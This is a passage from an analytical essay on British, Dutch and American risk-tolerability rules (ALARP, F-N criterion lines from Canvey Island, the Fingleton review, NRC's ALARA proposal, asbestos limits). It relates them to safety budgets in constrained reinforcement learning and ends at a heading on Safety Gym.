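For example, two plants might each be able to prevent £100,000 of expected harm. One exposes a few neighbours to a risk just under the ceiling, while the other exposes a large town to a risk of about 1 in a million per person. With these factors, the first operator must spend up to £1 million and the second only up to £100,000, although both measures would save the same number of lives on average. The sliding factor therefore favours people who bear an unusually high risk. That seems fair to them, but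 a fixed sum will not always save as many lives as it could.

ONR gives slightly different numbers and traces them to the Sizewell B inquiry, where John Locke, a former director general of HSE, suggested a factor of up to 3 for workers. For the public, he suggested about 2 at low risks and about 10 at higher ones. The difference between 1 and 2 at low risks matters because a factor of 1 lets an operator refuse any measure that costs slightly more than it is worth. That is hard to reconcile with a legal test of *gross* disproportion that applies at every level of risk.

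The two end points also do not determine the factor between them. At a risk of 1 in 100,000, the factor would be about 1.8 if it rose in a straight line with the risk, but about 3.2 if each doubling of the risk raised it by the same percentage. A measure that costs £250,000 and prevents £100,000 of harm would be optional on the first assumption and compulsory on the second.

The factor depends on the risk before the operator adds the measure, so the order of improvements matters here too. When the factor is 10, the operator must adopt a £500,000 measure that prevents £100,000 of harm. If the operator first makes a cheaper improvement that lowers the factor to 3, it may refuse the £500,000 measure, even if that measure would still prevent the same amount of harm.

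The disproportion factor never falls below 1, or 2 on Locke's figures, whereas the multiplier λ in constrained training can fall to zero. A designer could copy this floor by making the penalty on harm rise with the current level of risk but never fall below the full value of the harm. Training would then still reward reductions in risk at any level, though less strongly at low levels.

### When guidelines become targets

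Companies have often used HSE's figures in ways HSE did not intend. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe mistakes they saw as safety consultants to the chemical industry. They concentrate on layer of protection analysis, a method in which engineers estimate how often a particular accident would happen despite the existing safeguards. If the estimate exceeds a target frequency, the plant needs another safeguard.

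HSE's figures for individual risk cover everything at work that could kill a person, whereas this method covers one accident at a time. Suppose a worker is exposed to ten possible accidents, each with a 1 in 2,000 chance per year of killing them. Each risk is below the 1 in 1,000 ceiling, but together they come to 1 in 200, which is five times the ceiling. The usual remedy is to make the target for each accident ten times stricter, which Stanley and colleagues consider a fair approximation in many cases.

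They also found some companies making the opposite mistake, reasoning that if a risk of 1 in 100,000 is tolerable for one person, the limit must fall to 1 in a million for each person when ten are exposed. But an individual's risk doesn't depend on how many others share it, and such errors can lead a company to buy expensive protection it doesn't need. Targets for similar plants sometimes differed by a factor of tens or hundreds, with no clear reason.

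Stanley and colleagues warn that people doing these analyses can lose sight of the ALARP principle. A guideline then becomes a pass mark, and engineers stop when they reach it instead of asking what else they could reasonably do. This happens easily, even in their own paper. They insist that companies must demonstrate ALARP whatever target they choose, but they also describe risks below 1 in a million as needing no further spending, which misstates the law.

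Reactor designers have aimed for the figures too. EDF Energy's *Review of PSA results*, part of the safety case for the UK EPR reactor, adopts design objectives that match the Basic Safety Objectives. The designers had good reason to, since HSE's guidance suggested that meeting the Objectives could give important support to an ALARP case. ONR's October 2025 guide still says new facilities should aim for them where reasonably practicable.

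The 2026 draft keeps the Basic Safety Level but renames the Objective the "regulatory focus level". This level only marks the point below which further scrutiny would be a poor use of ONR's time, provided the risk estimate is credible, and ONR tells inspectors that it is not a target.

The new name is more accurate, but the tolerable region for an individual's risk of death from nuclear accidents still runs from 1 in 10,000 a year down to 1 in a million. Whatever ONR calls the lower figure, a designer who knows that inspectors will stop asking for improvements there has a strong reason to aim for it.

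## Canvey Island: limits on accidents that kill many people

Suppose a supermarket opens near a chemical works, on land where a resident would face a 1 in 100,000 chance of death each year from an accident at the works. A customer who spends an hour a week in the shop runs a risk of only about 1 in 17 million, far inside the broadly acceptable region. But an accident on a busy Saturday could kill hundreds of customers. HSE used a similar case in its 1992 guidance on tolerability to show that individual risk does not measure how many people one accident could kill. Regulators therefore also consider societal risk, the chance of accidents that harm many people at once. The British limit on societal risk goes back to a dispute over Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary.

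### How Canvey became the benchmark

In the 1970s about 33,000 people lived on Canvey Island, close to a methane terminal, two tank farms and the oil and chemical plants of nearby Thurrock. Both roads off the island met at a single roundabout. Two oil companies also had permission to build refineries there. The local MP, Sir Bernard Braine, protested in Parliament in July 1974. A public inquiry followed, and one of its assessors suggested studying all the risks in the area together, including fires and explosions that might spread from one site to the next. Hansard (1978) records that ministers asked for that study in 1976. Its report came out in June 1978.

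The investigators visited each installation and estimated what could go wrong, how often, and how many people it might kill or injure. None of the companies had done this systematically for accidents that could hurt their neighbours. The report's proposals included emptying a liquefied gas pipeline, improving the walls around storage tanks and enforcing an 8-knot speed limit for ships. Together, the improvements could cut the risk by half, or perhaps by three quarters. HSE saw no need to close the existing plants and did not object to the refineries, as long as the builders met its conditions. About a thousand residents came to a public meeting and were not persuaded. In a Commons debate that August, also in Hansard, Braine called the conclusion about the refineries "lunatic".

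Braine also objected to averaging the risk over the whole area. According to the report, people there faced three times the risk of people elsewhere in the country, but the area was nine miles long, and he argued that families beside the methane terminal were in far more danger than that. A minister replied that the team had assessed five separate places on the island. This dispute concerned individual risk, so an estimate of total deaths across the area could not resolve it.

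HSE published a second report in 1981, and ministers judged that the risk, after improvements, was just tolerable. Twenty years later HSE based its limit for all major industrial sites on that judgement. Under this limit, the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if the estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

The origin of the 1 in 5,000 figure is clearer than that of the 50 deaths. A table in the 1992 guidance gives 1 in 5,000 as the yearly chance of a Canvey accident that kills or seriously injures more than 1,500 people, with a note that this probably overestimates the danger. The guidance also describes a government committee's 1991 study of the transport of dangerous substances, which took the just tolerable point at Canvey to be 500 deaths at 1 in 5,000. HSE's 2001 text cites both Canvey and the committee but gives 50 deaths instead of 500, without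 explaining the change. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the 2001 limit is ten times stricter than the committee's.

The limit therefore rests on the risk ministers were willing to tolerate at one place where the industry already existed. HSE warned that the limit might not suit very different risks, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium, and it applies to learned systems only by analogy.

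The limit has not worked as an absolute ceiling even for chemical plants. *Recent developments in the use of societal risk assessment* (2009), by O'Donnell of HSE, reported that about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major hazard sites exceeded it. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of such sites and since withdrawn, called the region above the limit "uncomfortably high". It said that HSE did not enforce risk reductions on the grounds of societal risk alone, and that operators should make the cheaper improvements voluntarily. But HSE's *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, also withdrawn, told inspectors to consider individual and societal risk separately and to require any measure that was reasonably practicable on either ground. Most respondents to a 2007 consultation wanted societal risk to count in decisions about safety measures and nearby building, but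 Stanley and colleagues found in 2018 that the government had still not settled how.

### Reading an F-N curve

An F-N curve plots a number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, F(N), on the vertical axis. An accident that kills 200 people therefore also counts toward F(20). Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies by ten.

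Suppose a plant can have three kinds of accident:

| Deaths | Frequency of this accident per year | F(N), this many deaths or more | Limit, 0.01/N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.00122 | 0.005 |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 0.00022 | 0.0005 |
| 200 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.00005 |

The curve falls in steps. F(N) stays at 0.00022 for every N from 3 to 20, then drops to 0.00002. The limits in the last column come from a criterion line, which the curve must not cross. Because the line keeps falling while each step is flat, an analyst only needs to check the three sizes in the table. This plant meets the limit at all three and comes closest to it at 20 deaths.

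The curve also gives the expected number of deaths per year, which is the sum F(1) + F(2) + F(3) and so on. An accident that kills 20 people counts once in each of the first 20 terms. For this plant the sum is 0.01, or one death per century on average.

HSE's 2001 limit is a single point, and turning it into a line requires a choice of slope. HSE's guidance for inspectors used a slope of -1, so that accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Since 50 × 1/5,000 = 0.01, the line is

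F(N) ≤ 0.01/N

The Canvey Island limits allow accidents that kill at least 10 people once in 1,000 years, and accidents that kill at least 100 once in 10,000 years. British nuclear sites have a stricter target. According to Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp's survey *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2026), the upper limit of the tolerable region for 100 deaths is once in 100,000 years.

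### A steeper line in the Netherlands

The same survey gives the Dutch criterion for nuclear plants, which applies to accidents with about ten deaths or more:

F(N) ≤ 0.001/N²

Under the Dutch limit, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be a hundred times rarer. Suppose one plant could have an accident that kills 10 people, with a frequency of 5 in a million a year, and another could have one that kills 100, with a frequency of 5 in 10 million a year. Both have an expected toll of 0.00005 deaths a year. The Dutch limit is 10 in a million a year for 10 deaths and 1 in 10 million for 100, so the smaller accident is at half its limit and the larger is at five times its limit. On the British line, both are at 0.5% of their limits.

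The Dutch have not treated such limits as absolute for hazardous substances either. Planners had an "orienting value" for group risk rather than a hard legal standard, according to *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid omgevingsveiligheid en de Omgevingswet* from NIPV, the Dutch public safety institute. The Environment Act that took effect in 2024 no longer prescribes a calculated F-N curve. Authorities must still take into account the chance that an accident kills ten or more people, as NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* explains. Some provinces kept the orienting value, including Zuid-Holland, whose *Handreiking externe veiligheid artikel 7.18* (2024) compares new developments with it.

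The evidence for a steep line, which treats 100 deaths in one accident as worse than 100 separate deaths, is thin. O'Donnell describes a literature review that found little sign that the public minds large accidents for their size alone. People care more about dreaded kinds of death, about accidents that suggest worse to come, and about whether a company or the government was to blame. HSE's project concluded that any extra concern about large accidents should be considered in the decision rather than built into the risk calculation.

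A steep line also implies very large losses for large accidents. In *F-N Criterion lines*, a set of slides, the engineering consultant Niels Peter Høj values preventing a single death at 7 million Swiss francs. With a slope of -2, each death in a 100-death accident counts 100 times as much as a death on its own, so the whole accident counts as a loss of 70 billion francs. A 1,000-death accident counts as a loss of 7 trillion. Høj recommends estimating the wider damage from large accidents directly instead of including it implicitly in the slope. Dutch policy was inconsistent on this point. The thesis *How safe is safe enough?* notes that the country's cost-benefit analyses for flood defences gave every death equal weight.

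### Turning the line into training constraints

An engineer can apply a criterion line to a learned system by choosing several levels of harm, N_1 to N_K, and limiting how often the system reaches each one. If the system runs m episodes a year, and H is the total harm in an episode, the policy π must satisfy

m × P_π(H ≥ N_k) ≤ F_k for every level k

Each of these is a chance constraint, a limit on the probability of an event. Under the British line, a system that runs a million episodes a year may harm 10 or more people in at most one episode in a billion.

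No single budget on expected cost accepts exactly the same systems as the Dutch line. The two plants above have equal expected deaths, so any budget on expected deaths that admits one admits the other. Squaring the number of deaths in each accident separates them, with costs of 0.0005 and 0.005 a year, and a budget of 0.001 then rejects the plant with the larger accident. Any system within that budget also meets the Dutch line at every accident size, because each accident with N or more deaths adds at least N² to the cost. But the budget also rejects some systems that the line allows. A plant with 10-death accidents at 8 in a million a year and 100-death accidents at 8 in 100 million a year is under the line at both sizes, yet its cost is 0.0016. Raising the budget to 0.0016 would admit this plant, but it would also admit a plant whose only accident kills 100 people at 16 in 100 million a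 year, which is over the line.

Checking the rule at every N, instead of at a few levels, makes it a stochastic dominance constraint. A policy satisfies this constraint if, for every N, harm of at least N is no more likely than under a reference distribution, which here comes from the criterion line. Such a policy is at least as good as the reference however heavily large accidents are weighted, as long as more deaths never count as less harm. A weaker version, second-order dominance, compares the average amount by which harm exceeds each threshold.

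If limits are set at only a few levels, a policy can exceed the line between them. With limits at 10 and 100 deaths on the British line, for example, a policy could cause 99-death accidents almost once in 1,000 years, about ten times as often as the line allows. Levels that double each time (10, 20, 40 and so on) reduce the possible excess to a factor of about two.

Training can reuse the method for ordinary budgets. The designer gives each level a cost of 1 if the episode's harm reaches it and 0 otherwise. The average of that cost is the probability of reaching the level, so each chance constraint becomes an expected-cost constraint with its own budget and multiplier λ. The algorithm sets the multipliers, which determine how heavily each severity is penalised. If the multipliers for 1, 10 and 100 injuries are 5, 40 and 900, an episode with 30 injuries incurs a penalty of 5 + 40 = 45, and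 one with 150 injuries incurs 945. As with a budget that applies to every run, the agent also has to track the harm it has already done.

The main difficulty is that the important events almost never happen. If an event occurs once in a billion episodes, training would usually end before the simulator produced a single example for the algorithm to learn from. Engineers can simulate dangerous conditions more often than they occur and then scale the results down to match the real frequency, or replace the sharp threshold with a gradual one so that near misses count. They can also limit the average harm in the worst episodes. If the worst 1 in 1,000 episodes average no more than 10 injuries, then at most 1 in 1,000 episodes can cause more than 10. Testing several harm levels at once gives several chances of a false pass, so the evidence for each has to be stronger.

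Adding levels does not create a duty to improve. Once the policy is under the limit at a given level, that level's multiplier falls towards zero, as it does with a single budget.

### The case against criterion lines

Andrew Evans and Neville Verlander argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997) that these lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. Whether a system passes depends only on the point where its curve comes closest to the line, or goes furthest above it.

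On the British line, a plant whose only possible accident kills 50 people reaches the limit at 1 in 5,000 a year, which is 0.01 expected deaths. Høj compares this kind of plant with one whose accidents range from 1 to 1,000 deaths and whose curve touches the line at every size. Its expected deaths are

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075 per year

Both plants are barely tolerable, although one kills seven and a half times as many people on average as the other. If the 50-death accident became 10% more frequent, the line would rule out the safer plant but still allow the more dangerous one.

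The inconsistency appears when systems are combined. *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) uses a limit line of 1/N for simplicity. If one system kills 10 people once in 10 years and another kills 100 people once in 100 years, each is exactly at its limit. Treated as one system with twice the allowance, they reach only 55% of the joint limit, although neither has changed. If both accidents were one and a half times as frequent, each system would be intolerable alone, but together they would be tolerable, at about 83% of the joint limit.

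Evans and Verlander would instead minimise expected disutility, the average harm after weighting each accident by how bad it is. This rule adds up consistently, and a CMDP can already calculate the disutility as an expected cost. Because the rule minimises harm instead of capping it, it gives a reason to keep improving at any level of risk, which a criterion line does not. But somebody still has to choose the weights, and if every death has equal weight, the rule would allow a small chance of killing 1,000 people in exchange for slightly fewer single deaths.

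HSE moved part of the way towards this view. O'Donnell's comparison of methods notes that Hirst had considered the objection in a 1998 paper, but it finds no significant disadvantage in F-N curves. However, HSE's guidance for inspectors came to use expected deaths as the preferred measure, with an upper boundary of 75,000. If the unit is deaths per million years, that is 0.075 deaths a year, which is the expected total for a plant on the F-N limit line at every accident size up to 1,000 deaths. Used alone, this boundary would allow a 50-death accident once in about 670 years, seven and a half times as often as the 2001 limit.

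A better defence is that a ceiling does not have to rank systems. In the British scheme it only identifies risks that need exceptional justification, and the ALARP comparison then determines which improvements to make. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* says that judgements about gross disproportion should reflect the possibility of many people dying at once, so the size of an accident can count in that comparison too. This answers the complaint about ranking fairly well, but not the complaint about combining systems, because someone must still decide what counts as one system.

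### When every copy has the same fault

HSE's limit applies to a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical units that one company controls at one location, a pipeline, or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. A fleet of vehicles running the same learned policy has no single location, but the vehicles can fail together.

A larger fleet causes more deaths at the same individual risk, as any widely used product does, but shared faults also make accidents larger. Suppose each of 10,000 vehicles has a 1 in a million chance per year of killing its passenger. If the failures are independent, the fleet causes an average of one death per century, and deaths almost always occur one at a time. Suppose instead that the failures come from a flaw in the vehicles' shared policy, which makes 100 of them crash at once every 10,000 years on average. Each passenger's risk and the expected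 toll are the same as before. Both fleets are exactly at the limit set by the British line. Under the Dutch line, the independent failures kill too few people at a time to count, while the simultaneous crash is 1,000 times as frequent as the limit allows.

Real failures may be more spread out in time. A faulty update might kill 60 people in 40 cities over three weeks before the company withdraws it, and lawyers could argue about whether that was one accident or 60. If this happened once in 1,000 years, it would be six times over the British limit either way. Under the Dutch formula, one accident with 60 deaths would be 3,600 times over the limit, while 60 accidents with one death each would fall outside the rule. When accidents vary in size up to 1,000 deaths, regrouping the same deaths can change the British result too, but by a factor of no more than about 7.5. For copied policies, this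 is a strong practical argument for the shallower British line.

Nuclear regulators have a similar problem with reactors that share a site. They traditionally set safety goals for each reactor separately, and Gordon and colleagues report that the Fukushima accidents of 2011 drew attention to events that affect several reactors at once. Britain applies its 100-death target to the whole site, but its accident dose targets to each facility.

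The 1991 transport study compared individual road and rail routes with the Canvey line, and it also added up the risk for the whole country. To get a comparison level for the national total, the committee multiplied the risk per tonne at Canvey by the tonnage of dangerous goods that Britain handled. It could not decide whether a total above that level was intolerable, so it used the level only to prompt closer study. A similar allowance per trip would let a vehicle company cause more deaths as its fleet grew, which may be reasonable if the benefits grow too. Under a fixed national limit, each trip would have to become safer as the number of trips increased.

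Training on separate episodes cannot reveal this kind of risk, because the simulator models each vehicle's failure as an isolated event. An engineer would have to simulate the whole fleet as one episode, introduce a shared fault such as a bad map update, and count the harm across all the vehicles. Some of the best protection comes from outside the policy. A company that sends each update to 100 vehicles first, and waits long enough for faults to appear, exposes 100 passengers to a new flaw instead of 10,000.

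## Should the duty continue below the limit? Radiation and asbestos rules in 2025 and 2026

In British law, the ALARP duty governs how much a dutyholder should do to reduce risk below a limit, whether the limit applies to one person or to a crowd. In 2025 and 2026, people in Britain and the United States argued about whether such a duty was worth having. A British government review blamed it for expensive and trivial improvements at nuclear sites, and the American nuclear regulator proposed abolishing its own version. But in May 2026 Great Britain decided to keep its existing limit on asbestos in workplace air, partly because the duty already brings exposure below it.

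### The complaint that ALARP works as a ratchet

Fingleton's 2025 review calls ALARP a ratchet, arguing that the duty sometimes forces risks and radiation doses ever lower even when the benefit is negligible. This happens partly because inspectors come to regard extra protection in one new plant's design as relevant good practice, so the designers of the next plant have to match it or explain why not. In the dispute over Hitachi-GE's spent fuel pool, for example, some inspectors relied on a 30-centimetre lift limit at Sizewell B, although the two reactors had fundamentally different designs.

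His best evidence concerns radiation doses. When regulators revised the safety assessment principles in 2006, they lowered the dose objectives because average doses in the industry had fallen. ONR has acknowledged that the reductions were "not prompted by reviews of risk estimates", which had hardly changed.

This is a real ratchet, but it is less obviously a mistake than Fingleton suggests. If most plants achieve a low dose, that is decent evidence that a low dose is practicable, and a regulator who ignored it would excuse the worst operators. But some of those plants may have paid far more for the low dose than it was worth, so a regulator who sets the benchmark at the industry average can lock in overspending along with good engineering.

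The same trend is only weak evidence that the duty works. Doses fell while the duty applied, but the legal limit on workers' doses also fell from 50 to 20 millisieverts a year at the start of 2000, and better equipment or the closure of old plants could have had a similar effect. One average for the whole industry can't separate these causes.

The air filters in Hitachi-GE's design are a good example of spending for almost no benefit, but the law probably didn't require them. Fingleton also mentions the Atomic Weapons Establishment, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads and was under the same legal duty. Instead of giving in to the regulator, it argued for proportionate earthquake protection in a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months.

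### Recommendation 6: presuming that a low risk is low enough

Fingleton proposed that the government define which nuclear risks are tolerable and which are broadly acceptable. It would then direct ONR and the Environment Agency to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP, unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary". He considered a full safe harbour, a fixed level at which a risk would automatically count as ALARP, but preferred a presumption that regulators could override.

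Suppose a site exposes 100,000 people to a risk of exactly 1 in a million a year each, and a measure costing £20,000 a year would halve that risk. The measure would prevent 0.05 deaths a year on average, a benefit of £100,000 if preventing a death is valued at £2 million. The law currently requires the operator to adopt the measure, although inspectors would probably not insist on it. Under Recommendation 6, the operator could skip the measure, and ONR would normally have to treat the risk as ALARP.

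A direction to regulators would not amend the 1974 Act, so the duty would remain in law. But few operators would keep looking for improvements that the regulator had instructions to regard as unnecessary.

An engineer could copy this arrangement in training. Let L be the broadly acceptable level, d the ceiling and p a price on each unit of harm. The policy π should then

maximise J_R(π) − p × max(0, J_C(π) − L)

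subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

The penalty p applies only to expected harm above L. If p is high enough to make every reduction down to L worthwhile, the result is the same as with an ordinary budget of L, because training isn't rewarded for reducing harm any further. Recommendation 6 differs from that budget only in that it would allow a policy between L and d if reducing the policy's harm any further took too great a sacrifice, whereas the budget forbids every policy above L.

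### A late panel and higher dose levels

In March 2026 the UK government did not issue the direction. It promised that an independent expert panel would define the terms for the nuclear sector by June, and said it would take further action if this did not achieve what Fingleton intended. The panel's job did not include changing the legal dose limits, the three bands or the assumption that radiation risk falls in proportion to dose with no safe threshold. But ministers had already decided that ONR's public dose objective of 0.02 millisieverts a year was overly conservative, because the average person in the UK receives 2.6 from all sources.

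That comparison shows that the risk is small, but not that a company may ignore it. Most of the 2.6 millisieverts comes from nature, which nobody can regulate, or from medical procedures, which benefit the person receiving the dose.

The panel missed its deadline, and by early December there was no sign of its report. ONR went ahead with its new safety assessment principles without it. In its July consultation, ONR (2026) said it would update the risk framework once it had the panel's findings, so the numbers in the final version, due in December, may soon change.

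Besides renaming the dose objectives "regulatory focus levels", the draft raises several of them:

| Who could receive the dose | Old objective (millisieverts) | New focus level (millisieverts) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone off the site, normal operation | 0.02 a year | 0.1 a year |
| Employees who don't work with radiation, normal operation | 0.1 a year | 0.5 a year |
| Anyone off the site, faults the design must withstand | 0.01 | 0.1 |
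| Anyone on the site, faults the design must withstand | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The first row is hard to reconcile with the rest of the framework. At a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, 0.1 millisieverts a year means a risk of 5 in a million. Yet ONR's draft still puts the bottom of the tolerable region at 1 in a million and describes the focus level as marking that boundary. One of these figures must change unless the estimate of radiation risk does, and the government has said it will not revise the model behind that estimate.

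ONR chose 0.1 for practical reasons. It looked at the doses people could receive around existing sites and modern designs, and at how accurately anyone can measure them. It did not offer a new estimate of the harm. Fingleton complained that regulators lowered the objectives in 2006 without any change in the risk estimates, and in 2026 ONR proposes to raise them, also without changing the risk estimates.

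### The case against loosening the British rules

Defenders of the old objectives reply that they were only guidance on when inspectors should stop asking for more. An operator could stop before reaching the objective if further measures were not reasonably practicable. If companies misread the objective as a target, the obvious fix is to correct the misreading, as ONR tries to do by renaming the objective, and leave the number alone. Fingleton answers that the old principles described the objectives as reflecting "modern standards and expectations", so companies had good reason to treat them as targets. Both points seem right, but Fingleton's concerns only the wording and doesn't support any particular dose.

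His international comparison also has a weakness, because it compares two different kinds of figures. He notes that Canadian and Japanese operators usually plan for public doses of no more than 0.1 to 0.3 millisieverts a year, far above the British 0.02. Those higher figures are dose constraints, which cap the dose from one source during planning, and operators are still supposed to reduce doses below them where reasonable. The British figure was the level below which inspectors stopped seeking further reductions. Actual doses can therefore be the same in both systems.

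Some critics think regulators should make the rules stricter instead. Webb (2026), in *Radiation Protection*, argues that recent evidence shows existing standards underestimate the danger to workers and the public. Webb also reports that unions, public health groups and environmental groups want governments to resist American pressure and review the evidence with the aim of tightening limits. If the critics are right about the evidence, the 5% figure is too low and each level in ONR's table carries more risk than the calculation above suggests.

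At a meeting in May 2026, campaigners also asked the energy department how weaker American standards would affect Britain, since Sizewell B stores spent fuel in American casks. According to the minutes, the department replied that the British regulator would check that risks were reduced so far as is reasonably practicable (DESNZ, 2026). The ratchet complaint does not account for this use of the duty, which still applies when another country changes the standard a supplier works to.

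39 Essex Chambers' *GOING NUCLEAR* quotes a complaint that Fingleton's review relies heavily on the Hinkley Point C power station without examining the developer's own decisions. The complaint mainly concerns wildlife protection, but a similar doubt applies to the filters, because the developer could have refused to fit them.

If 10,000 neighbours each received 0.1 millisieverts a year instead of 0.02, the no-threshold model predicts about 0.04 extra deaths a year, or one every 25 years. At £2 million a death, preventing them would be worth £80,000 a year. This estimate is rough. Few sites would expose so many people to the highest dose, and the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations underlie both British and American rules, warns against adding up tiny doses in this way because the results are so uncertain. Still, £80,000 a year would pay for a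 cheap improvement, though not for rebuilding part of a power station.

### The American proposal to abolish the duty

American rules require nuclear operators to keep doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA), which ONR considers broadly equivalent to ALARP. President Trump's executive order of May 2025 told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reconsider both ALARA and the no-threshold model. According to the American Institute of Physics (AIP), the order said that they "lack sound scientific basis and produce irrational results". On 1 July 2026 the commission proposed to delete ALARA from its regulations. Michigan Public's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) describes the standard as fifty years old.

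The dose limits would stay. Below them, the commission would use what it calls a graded approach, in which operators must take more rigorous precautions as workers' doses approach the limit (Fortune, 2026). A training algorithm could do something similar with a penalty that is small at low levels of harm and rises steeply near the budget.

The NRC's own explanation gives the old rule a surprising amount of support. In 2021 the commission rejected three petitions against the no-threshold model, at least one of which also called for removing ALARA. It said that operators only had to take reasonable measures to track exposures and reduce them if necessary, and did not have to achieve the lowest possible dose. In the 2026 proposal, the commission agrees that this description is still true, but blames the way people have applied the rules, often "without a reasonable stopping point". As evidence,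 it reports that companies differ widely in how much they will spend to avoid a given dose, and generally spend far more than the commission's own published value.

This does suggest overspending, but the commission's published value can't be what makes companies exceed it. They may be worried about inspectors, lawsuits or bad publicity, and some of those worries would remain without ALARA. If the problem is that nobody knows when to stop, the commission could have kept the duty and given it an end point by telling companies that they may stop at its published value.

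The estimated savings are also small. The commission expects the whole package of changes to save the industry $9.53 million a year, and federal and state regulators a little under $1 million. If all the industry's savings went to the country's 90 or so power reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year. The commission says it could not quantify some of the benefits, and a new reactor might gain more than an old one. But the estimate would probably be larger if ALARA had been seriously damaging the industry.

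Part of the explanation is that existing operators may carry on as before. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that the commission expects that anyone who complies with the present rules will also comply with the new ones. The law firm Pillsbury adds that earlier licensing decisions based on ALARA would remain in effect. Any rise in exposure would therefore probably come slowly, as companies redesign their programmes or build new plants.

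The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was "not lowering the standard for safety". The proposal would keep the annual limits the same but let some workers exceed certain ones if their doses over several years stayed low enough. It would also allow case-by-case variances from the public limits.

The American limit for workers is 50 millisieverts a year, compared with 20 in Britain, because in 1991 the commission chose not to follow the ICRP's lower recommendation. On the 5% estimate, a year's work at the American limit carries a 1 in 400 risk of fatal cancer, two and a half times HSE's ceiling for workers. A limit that high needs a further requirement to keep ordinary doses well below it. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, warns that people living near nuclear facilities could also receive higher doses if the change is adopted.

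Health records are unlikely to settle who is right. The commission points out that about 20% of Americans can expect to die of solid cancers, which hides any effect of very low doses. Suppose 10,000 people each receive 0.1 millisieverts a year for 50 years. The no-threshold model predicts 2.5 extra deaths on top of about 2,000 that would happen anyway. Chance alone could easily move the total by 40 in either direction, so a study could not detect the extra deaths or rule them out. Dose records could show whether exposure rose after the end of ALARA, but not whether the increase hurt anyone.

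The proposal appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 15 July, with comments due by 31 August, according to the National Law Review (2026). No final rule had appeared by early December, though ASNT, a professional society for people who inspect materials with radiation and other methods, says one could take effect in early 2027. The industry is also seeking change internationally, and in late November the World Nuclear Association asked the ICRP to adopt a simpler approach to very low doses.

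### Asbestos: the duty as a reason not to tighten the limit

In Great Britain, the air that workers breathe may contain at most 0.1 asbestos fibres per millilitre, averaged over four hours. Employers must also reduce exposure as far below that limit as is reasonably practicable. European Union countries had to lower their limit to 0.01, averaged over eight hours, by December 2025. Britain decided in May 2026 to keep its limit at 0.1, which left it about ten times looser than the EU's. The duty to reduce exposure further is supposed to make up at least some of the difference.

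In principle, the duty could reduce exposure below the limit. Suppose that stripping a ceiling dry would put 0.08 fibres per millilitre into the air, and that wetting it first would cut this to 0.02 for a few pounds. Both methods would meet the limit, but the duty would require wetting. On a harder job, the best practicable controls might get no lower than 0.05. That job could go ahead under the duty, while a limit of 0.01 would either stop it or make the workers depend on respirators.

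To show that the duty has this effect in practice, one would need air samples from comparable jobs over many years that show exposure falling while the limit stayed the same. The 0.1 limit has covered every type of asbestos since 2006, which is long enough to look for a trend. Even a clear fall would need careful interpretation. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, so exposure should decline anyway as buildings are stripped or demolished. Contractors who monitor the air are probably more careful than an electrician who drills into an old panel without knowing what is in it. Samplers also sit outside the respirator, so they record more fibres than the worker inhales.

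Death figures are even less useful as evidence. Mesothelioma, a cancer caused mainly by asbestos, still kills more than 2,000 people a year in Britain, but it usually takes decades to develop. Most of those who die breathed in the fibres long before 2006, when the rules were much weaker.

The 0.1 limit is difficult to defend whether or not the duty already keeps most exposures below 0.01. If it does, a limit of 0.01 would require little more of careful employers and would help catch careless ones. If exposures are often above 0.01, the duty is not achieving what the European limit requires. The best defence is that measuring such low concentrations reliably takes longer sampling or an electron microscope, so even an employer with clean air would have to pay to prove it. That could justify keeping the limit, depending on the price of testing and how many workers are exposed to between 0.01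 and 0.1 fibres.

### Real reductions and negligible ones

The claims that the duty drives real reductions and that it wastes money on negligible ones can both be true, because they concern very different exposures. Cutting a worker's dose from 15 to 5 millisieverts a year removes an annual risk of about 1 in 2,000, which is worth £1,000 a year at £2 million a death. Cutting a neighbour's dose from 0.1 to 0.02 millisieverts removes a risk of 1 in 250,000, worth £8 a year. Both of the worker's doses are well below the American limit, so that limit alone would not require the reduction.

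ALARP already has a stopping point, since it doesn't require a measure if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Fingleton and the NRC mostly show that companies don't do this calculation, or ignore the result. With a fixed stopping level, companies needn't do the calculation for risks below it, which is an advantage when the amounts at stake are tiny. But a level based on individual risk doesn't reflect how many people are exposed.

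Neither the fall in British doses nor the American spending figures show what exposures would have been without the duty, because a regulator can't run the same power station both with and without it. An engineer can make that comparison for a learned system by training it once with only a budget and once with an added penalty on harm below the budget, then measuring how much the penalty reduces both harm and reward.

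## Safety Gym: a fixed budget of 25, and what can be added below it

In November 2019 OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing agents that learn under a safety constraint. Later benchmarks have copied its format and often its limit, an average cost of 25 per episode. Once an agent gets under 25, nothing in its training rewards it for being safer. An engineer can add a reason to go lower in several ways, which give very different results once technology improves.

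### Three robots and one limit

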